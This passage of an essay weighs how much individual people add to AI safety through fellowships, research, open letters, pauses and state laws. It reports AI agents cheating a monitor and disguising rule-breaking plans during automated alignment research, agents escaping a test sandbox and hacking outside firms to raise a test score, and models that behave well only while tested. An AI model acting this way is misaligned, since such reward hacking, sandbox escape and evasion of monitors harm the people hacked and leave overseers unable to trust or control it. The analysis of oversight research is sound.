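Suppose Maya gets one of the 126 offers. She would do safety research worth 10 points during the fellowship, and Tom, who is first on the waiting list, would do 9 points' worth. (These scores are invented.) If Maya declines, Tom gets her place, so by accepting she seems to add 1 point rather than 10.

Tom might stay in the field even if Maya accepts. Suppose he takes a job at another safety organisation, which would otherwise have hired Lena, and Lena goes to work for a bank. Lena would have done 8 points' worth of research. The two posts produce 10 + 9 = 19 points with Maya in the field and 9 + 8 = 17 without her. Maya has added 2 points, the difference between her output and that of the person who ends up outside the field. If Lena instead takes a job making AI more capable, the gain is smaller and could become a loss.

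Suppose that Maya leaves her place to Tom, then persuades a donor and a mentor to create another one. The new place goes to someone who would otherwise have left the field, and who does 7 points of research. The mentor gives up 3 points of his own research to supervise, so Maya has added 4. With these numbers, creating a place does twice as much good as filling one. Filling one would do more good if the mentor gave up 6 points, or if Maya were an exceptional researcher who would do 20.

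Neither Maya nor MATS can easily find out whether she is exceptional. MATS (2026) compared what it knew about applicants with the ratings that mentors later gave them. Depending on the cohort, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but the mentors rated them no higher. Since nobody rated the people MATS rejected, we can learn little from the comparison about the bottom of the pool, where the gap is probably large. Near the cut-off, it suggests that Tom might well do better than Maya.

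On Nefsky's account, Maya may have only a weak reason to accept the place rather than leave it to Tom, because with 63 people waiting, a catastrophe won't happen for lack of someone to accept. She may have a much stronger reason to work hard if she does accept, because once she has started, nobody else will do her share of the research if she neglects it. Applying still makes sense if she thinks she could be good at the work, because the mentors, though they choose imperfectly, can choose better from a larger pool.

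*AI safety undervalues founders* argues for creating jobs in the field, which it says gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start and run organisations. The post acknowledges a conflict of interest, since its writer founded such an organisation. It answers the objection that good ideas are scarcer than people by listing research programmes that could take on more staff. Wen and colleagues' surplus of research directions supports that answer, but a direction that excites its inventors may not be worth much to safety.

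Few applicants can found an organisation or mentor anyone straight away. But most senior researchers were once junior ones, so a place that adds 2 points this summer may add more in five years if the person who takes it becomes a mentor. Rejection can also discourage people so much that they give up on AI safety entirely, as a frequently rejected applicant warns in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*.

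### AI systems as researchers

All of this assumes that people will do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of it instead. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken belief;
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak;
- following instructions hidden in the data the model is processing;
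- seeking power;
- deception;
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a way to train a small model to behave better, and described it in a short paper. Once a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents could then read one another's results and try again.

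The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

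The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the smallest share for sycophancy and the largest for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, all except hallucination, privacy and concealing uncertainty. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

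The comparison favored the agents. They tried about 150 methods per failure, and the highest of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck, while the humans got no results back and couldn't revise their ideas. Anthropic says it regards the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. On deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap, while the six human ideas closed 20% on average. But when Anthropic compares the best method from each side, Claude's is only 20% better.

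Cost may matter more than who won. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour and that of a researcher at $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips for training, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. A researcher whose only contribution is another idea for fixing a well-measured fault could soon make no difference.

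Earlier human work was still useful to the agents. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey of the literature, the share of the sycophancy gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although that was a single run. In 30 further runs, starting the agents from a human researcher's new idea made no difference, but the agents with and without the idea had read the same literature.

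### Choosing the problems and checking the answers

People had also decided which ten failures to study and how to measure them. When the agents worked toward a single test, their methods didn't carry over to others, so the methods were useful partly because the tests varied. If nobody has built a test for a failure, perhaps because it is new or very rare, the agents have nothing to improve on. A person who discovers such a failure, or builds a good test for it, may therefore contribute more as the agents get better. One of the measures Chen and colleagues used, an auditing tool called Petri, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so whoever created the fellowship post behind it also contributed to the automated research.

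The worst shortage could be of people to check the agents' work. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which would take one person about 40 working weeks to inspect at an hour each. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of them. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in some it disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might try harder.

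Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, for four reasons. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents make mistakes that don't look like human ones. Some of their solutions may rely on arguments people can't evaluate. And copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred papers that agree may provide little more evidence than one. A thousand such agents could then resemble Fanciullo's single mechanism, which either fills the cart or leaves it empty.

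Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to problems that are hard to check. They chose failures with public tests partly so that wrong answers would show up in the scores, which makes their experiment a poor guide to harder problems, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

More hopeful researchers expect automation to increase the total amount of safety research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of testing, including of the methods people use to evaluate AI systems. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, have already built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. If this continues, safety research could keep up with the companies even though its human workforce grows much more slowly. Newcomers would then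 have to offer something the agents can't, and MATS's interviews suggest that automation is already raising the standard for them.

### Whether the research bears on catastrophe

None of this gives anyone a reason of Nefsky's kind unless the research bears on catastrophe. Some of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, such as social bias and privacy violations, do real harm but are unlikely to kill millions of people. Deception and power seeking are closer to what people fear. But most of the experiments used small models, and training a small model not to lie in a test doesn't show that the same training would work on a system that can recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. In one trial on a much stronger model, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released.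 That trial measured only the same ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

A reader of the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared AI safety research with aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers had many ways to measure whether an autopilot met its specification, yet aircraft still flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as designed. Specialists in human behaviour from outside the field had to explain how pilots misunderstood what the system was doing. By the same reasoning, safety researchers could pass every test they set themselves and still miss the danger that matters.

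Some people have similar worries about those entering the field. One critic claims that by the end of a MATS programme, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Someone at MATS disputes that. He says fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years ago, and he considers this an improvement. He adds that most mentors want people who can carry out research well, and think judgement about what matters can come later. The critic replies that most of the mentors he respects don't necessarily know what is most important for the field either.

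Companies put some of this research to use. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and the company calls it a key component of the safeguards it adopted for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. If those safeguards ever stop an attack, the fellow will have helped to prevent a catastrophe. But this is Anthropic's own account, the fellow worked under its mentors, and the method would not help against a model that its developers had lost control of.

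Critics who worry about losing control often want slower and deeper work. One researcher who mentors at MATS thought a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session addressed shallow questions. He blames the incentives, because a finished paper helps a fellow's career more than three months of thinking does. He has started choosing fellows who would be happy just to think, as he did during his own internship in 2017. If agents take over the short, measurable projects, people may have more reason to work this way. But he and the fellows will find it hard to tell whether the thinking has helped.

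## Records of campaigns and laws on AI risk

Campaigners and officials also struggle to tell whether their work has helped, but they leave more public records than researchers do, such as lists of signatures and legislators' votes. To judge whether campaigns help, we can compare what campaigners asked for with what happened next, and consider what else could explain the outcome.

### Two open letters

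In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform the best human minds. The signers called for a ban on developing it until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do so safely, and "strong public buy-in". According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), more than 700 people had signed at the launch. The institute claimed over 15,000 signatures later that day, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) afterwards reported over 50,000. Early signers included Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon.

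The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026 with the signatures of 1,134 employees of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signers later reached 1,386. They warned that AI systems might soon do much of the research that improves AI, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing such research if necessary, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for a halt. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

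The modest request helped to attract signers who disagreed about almost everything else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Zvi's enthusiastic blog commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the drafters with separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself, and with avoiding words like "pause". If Zvi is right, the few people who chose the wording each contributed far more than a typical signer, though the letter would have achieved little without signers.

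By early December 2026, neither group had got what it asked for. Congress had not banned superintelligence, although the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), counted such bans among the proposals attracting support in both parties. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI (Phillips, *Call Me A Radical*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute had achieved less with its letter of March 2023, which companies ignored when it called for a six-month halt to AI training.

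The employees' request fared a little better with diplomats. In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials were also discussing how to share methods of testing advanced systems, which could help with pacing, but they had not agreed on a way to slow anything down. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in November he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

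### The training pauses of 2026

Some AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, but the dates and the companies' own explanations mostly suggest causes other than the signatures.

On 21 July, a week before the employees' letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Both companies had a strong reason to act even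 if nobody had signed anything. OpenAI's breach probably also persuaded some employees to sign, so it could have led to both a pause and a long list of signatures.

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test because, according to the company, no incident prompted it. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic thus slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals, though the signers had said companies were under great pressure not to.

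But Amodei signed the employees' letter himself, and he may have done so in July because he already held the views that led to the delay. The first reason he gave for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. The essay's title does echo the letter, and in November OpenAI proposed a "pacing measure" based on how well its models predict text. So the letter may have given companies a way to talk about slowing down, or the signers may have been using a phrase already common in their offices.

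Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delay is much of a concession, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, and Amodei presented it as a safety measure eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The piece accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. An outside review had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company may still be moving faster than before, even with the delay.

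Politicians could also draw on several warnings. In September, dozens of organisations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards in a letter hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how Democrats called for new restrictions in November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies. Sanders mentioned voters' reactions during the midterm campaign and warnings from people who had spent decades creating AI. That description fits some signers of both letters, but it also fits Hinton, who had given interviews for years.

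On Nefsky's account, each of these warnings could have helped. If Sanders needed to hear from many experts before he would call AI a national emergency, the early warnings could have contributed even though none changed his mind alone. If one dramatic breach would have persuaded him anyway, his speech didn't depend on the letters. His speech doesn't show which is true, and he may not know.

The employees' letter could also have worked by changing what the signers knew about one another. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. An engineer who worried in private could now see that hundreds of colleagues worried too, and so could her managers. A thousand signatures do this far better than ten.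 One more hardly changes the total, but it might matter a good deal to the people who share the signer's office.

### A protest, and what numbers do

Protests on AI risk have been much smaller than the lists of signatures. In June 2025 about 60 people joined a PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind's London office and staged a mock trial of the company. They accused Google of breaking a promise about safety testing by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing a safety report. Google had published a report some weeks after the release and more than two months before the protest, so the protest cannot have caused its publication. In August TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter organised by PauseAI that made the same accusation. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

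The protest got no concession from Google, but it may have helped win over some of the parliamentarians. To find out, we would need to know how many of them had heard about it before they signed. A campaigner could also have approached all 60 by email.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because they drew more people. Chenoweth later observed that none of these campaigns had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, but added in 2020 that campaigns in Brunei and Bahrain had passed that level and failed.

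In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, or 40,000 times the crowd outside Google DeepMind. PauseAI could still succeed without those numbers, because it doesn't need to overthrow anyone, and a legislature can pass a safety law that most of the public has barely heard of. Chenoweth and Stephan's study is also a poor guide to what a company will do, since a company can ignore a crowd that can't vote it out. Their view that large campaigns often win because soldiers and officials stop obeying the government may be more useful. AI companies similarly depend on a few thousand skilled employees, who could slow a project much more by refusing to work on it than by signing a letter.

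Studies like this one can't easily show that a campaign's size helps it succeed, because people are more willing to join a campaign that looks likely to win. Andreas Madestam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) by using the weather on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country. Fewer people came where it rained, and rain on one day has nothing to do with a district's politics. Where it stayed dry, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, with each extra protester leading to more than one extra vote, and members of Congress afterwards voted more conservatively.

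This is good evidence that the number of protesters can matter, and someone who protested where it stayed dry could reasonably think that turning up had been worth it. But the estimate is an average over everyone whom the rain kept at home. Madestam and colleagues can't distinguish people who might have gone on to found a local group and recruit hundreds of voters from people who would have waved a flag and gone home.

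Tea Party supporters also had a party to vote for. Campaigners on AI risk may be getting closer to that in the United States, where 56% of voters in one exit poll in November 2026 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

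Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, in *Demonstrating Power* (2017), showed Belgian politicians television reports of a demonstration and varied what the reports showed. The reports influenced the politicians more when the crowd was large and its members agreed with one another. If the same holds for AI, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence and campaigners for cheaper electricity may gain numbers by marching together, but have less influence than an equally large crowd with a single demand. The experiment measured what politicians thought and intended, not how they later voted.

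### Two state laws and their votes

While Congress hesitated, several states passed laws on the most powerful AI models. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, requires developers of these models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In May 2026, Illinois passed a similar bill, SB 315, that also requires annual independent safety audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the audits a first in American AI legislation and gives the Illinois votes.

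| Chamber | Votes for | Votes against | Votes needed | Other supporters who would have had to drop out to make one pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Assembly | 119 | 22 | 76 | 43 |
| New York Senate | 58 | 1 | 32 | 26 |
| Illinois House | 110 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Illinois Senate | 52 | 5 | 30 | 22 |

No legislator came close to being pivotal. Under the formula that divides responsibility by the number of votes that would have had to change to defeat the bill, each supporter in the Illinois House has a responsibility of 1/51. An ordinary member who supported the bill could have missed the vote without endangering it.

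However, the margins make the bills look more certain to pass than they were. Leaders usually bring a bill to the floor only when they expect it to pass, and members with doubts gain little by opposing one that will pass anyway. Many bills die without a vote because a committee or a leader never takes them up. The outcome in the Illinois House was probably settled by the time of the vote, but it may have been very uncertain some weeks earlier.

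A governor can be pivotal even when a bill passes by a large margin. In 2024 California's legislature passed an ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite parts of it. The changes brought it closer to a milder law that California had adopted that year, and cut the largest fine for repeat offenders from $30 million to $3 million. Both of New York's chambers had passed the bill with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature rarely overrides vetoes, and members who vote for a bill won't necessarily defy a governor to save it. Hochul could therefore insist on changes that no single member of the Assembly could have obtained.

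### The work before the vote

Legislators and their staff, lobbyists and witnesses shape a bill long before the vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate adopted four floor amendments, the first of which replaced the bill's entire text. The Senate also had another bill with the same title, SB 3312, which it sent back to committee the day after it passed SB 315. If SB 315 had stalled, its supporters could probably have put much of its text into SB 3312.

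Illinois legislators also had earlier laws to copy, and modelled SB 315 on those in New York and California, according to Capitol News Illinois. After Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice, and the bill's sponsor tried again with a milder version that became law. So the people who worked on SB 1047 may have helped to bring about laws in three states even though their own bill failed. It is harder to argue that Illinois needed any one of them, because drafters elsewhere needed much less help once one state had a workable text.

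LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Senator Cristina Castro became a co-sponsor on 30 May, after both chambers had passed the bill. Her sponsorship came too late to help it pass, though it may have pleased voters or shown support for future AI bills.

A contributor can change what a law contains without affecting whether it passes. Illinois's SB 315 could almost certainly have passed without its audit requirement, and perhaps more easily. Whoever persuaded the drafters to include audits may have been pivotal for that part of the law, which may be the most useful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as largely harmonised and says that together they amount to a national standard, since developers offer their models everywhere. If so, companies would have had to publish safety plans even without the Illinois law, but they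 would not have had to undergo its audits, which begin in 2028.

A similar test applies to testimony. A committee that hears ten witnesses say AI is dangerous would probably have reached the same view after hearing nine. A witness who notices that a definition leaves out the most dangerous models can get the text changed on her own, though she may not know beforehand whether another witness has noticed it too.

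Both sides lobbied over the RAISE Act in New York. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the bill in the Assembly and was running for Congress. The following month, more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Hochul asking her to sign the bill without changes. She signed it with changes. That outcome is consistent with both sides having some influence, but she might have done the same without the parents' letter if she simply preferred California's approach.

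When opponents are lobbying hard, a supporter has more reason to think the bill might fail for lack of support. This gives the 150th parent some reason to sign, even if Hochul would not have noticed one fewer name. It also gives a lobbyist paid to weaken the bill some reason to think his work matters, and if the bill would have prevented a catastrophe, he could help cause one.

Congress could override all three laws at once with a weaker federal standard, in which case having three would give no more protection than having one. This is why the organisations that wrote to the Senate asked it to let states go further than a federal standard requires.

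### Tracing one person's part

Historians can sometimes use legislative records to trace a change in a law to one person, because an amendment has a sponsor and clerks keep the versions of the text before and after it. They can then ask what the law would have required without that amendment. But the sponsor may have taken the amendment from a lobbyist, who may have borrowed it from an academic.

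Signatures and marches are harder to trace, because a politician sees a crowd rather than the individuals in it. To show that crowd size mattered, researchers need similar places where it differed for an unrelated reason, such as the rain in 2009. Nobody can make that comparison for the Statement on Superintelligence, which appeared once, to the whole world, in the same year as many other warnings. Measuring the effect of one signer would be harder still. What she added depends on whom she reached, and she may have persuaded three friends to sign or simply been counted by the campaign.

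The people who know most about a decision may not want to describe it accurately. A company would rather attribute a pause to its principles than to a scandal, and a campaign group that depends on donations has an incentive to claim credit for a new law. Failed campaigns also leave fewer records, since few people write about bills that never reached a committee. A list of successes would therefore make campaigning look more effective than it is.

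One person's contribution should be easier to see in the next Congress, where the margins are narrower than in Illinois. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a determined opposition, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 if every senator votes. A bill on AI safety would therefore need at least four Republicans, or eleven if Trump vetoed it, assuming every Democrat supported it. Bipartisan talks on AI safety stalled in September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, but the Republican Ted Cruz has since said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. A constituent who helps persuade one wavering Republican senator could do far more than someone who adds another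 call to Sanders's office.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado tried to use his vote for Democratic leader to get a special committee on AI. In November he withheld his endorsement from both candidates while urging them to create one, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, supported a joint committee with the House. Chuck Schumer, the other, won on 1 December without saying whether he would agree to one.
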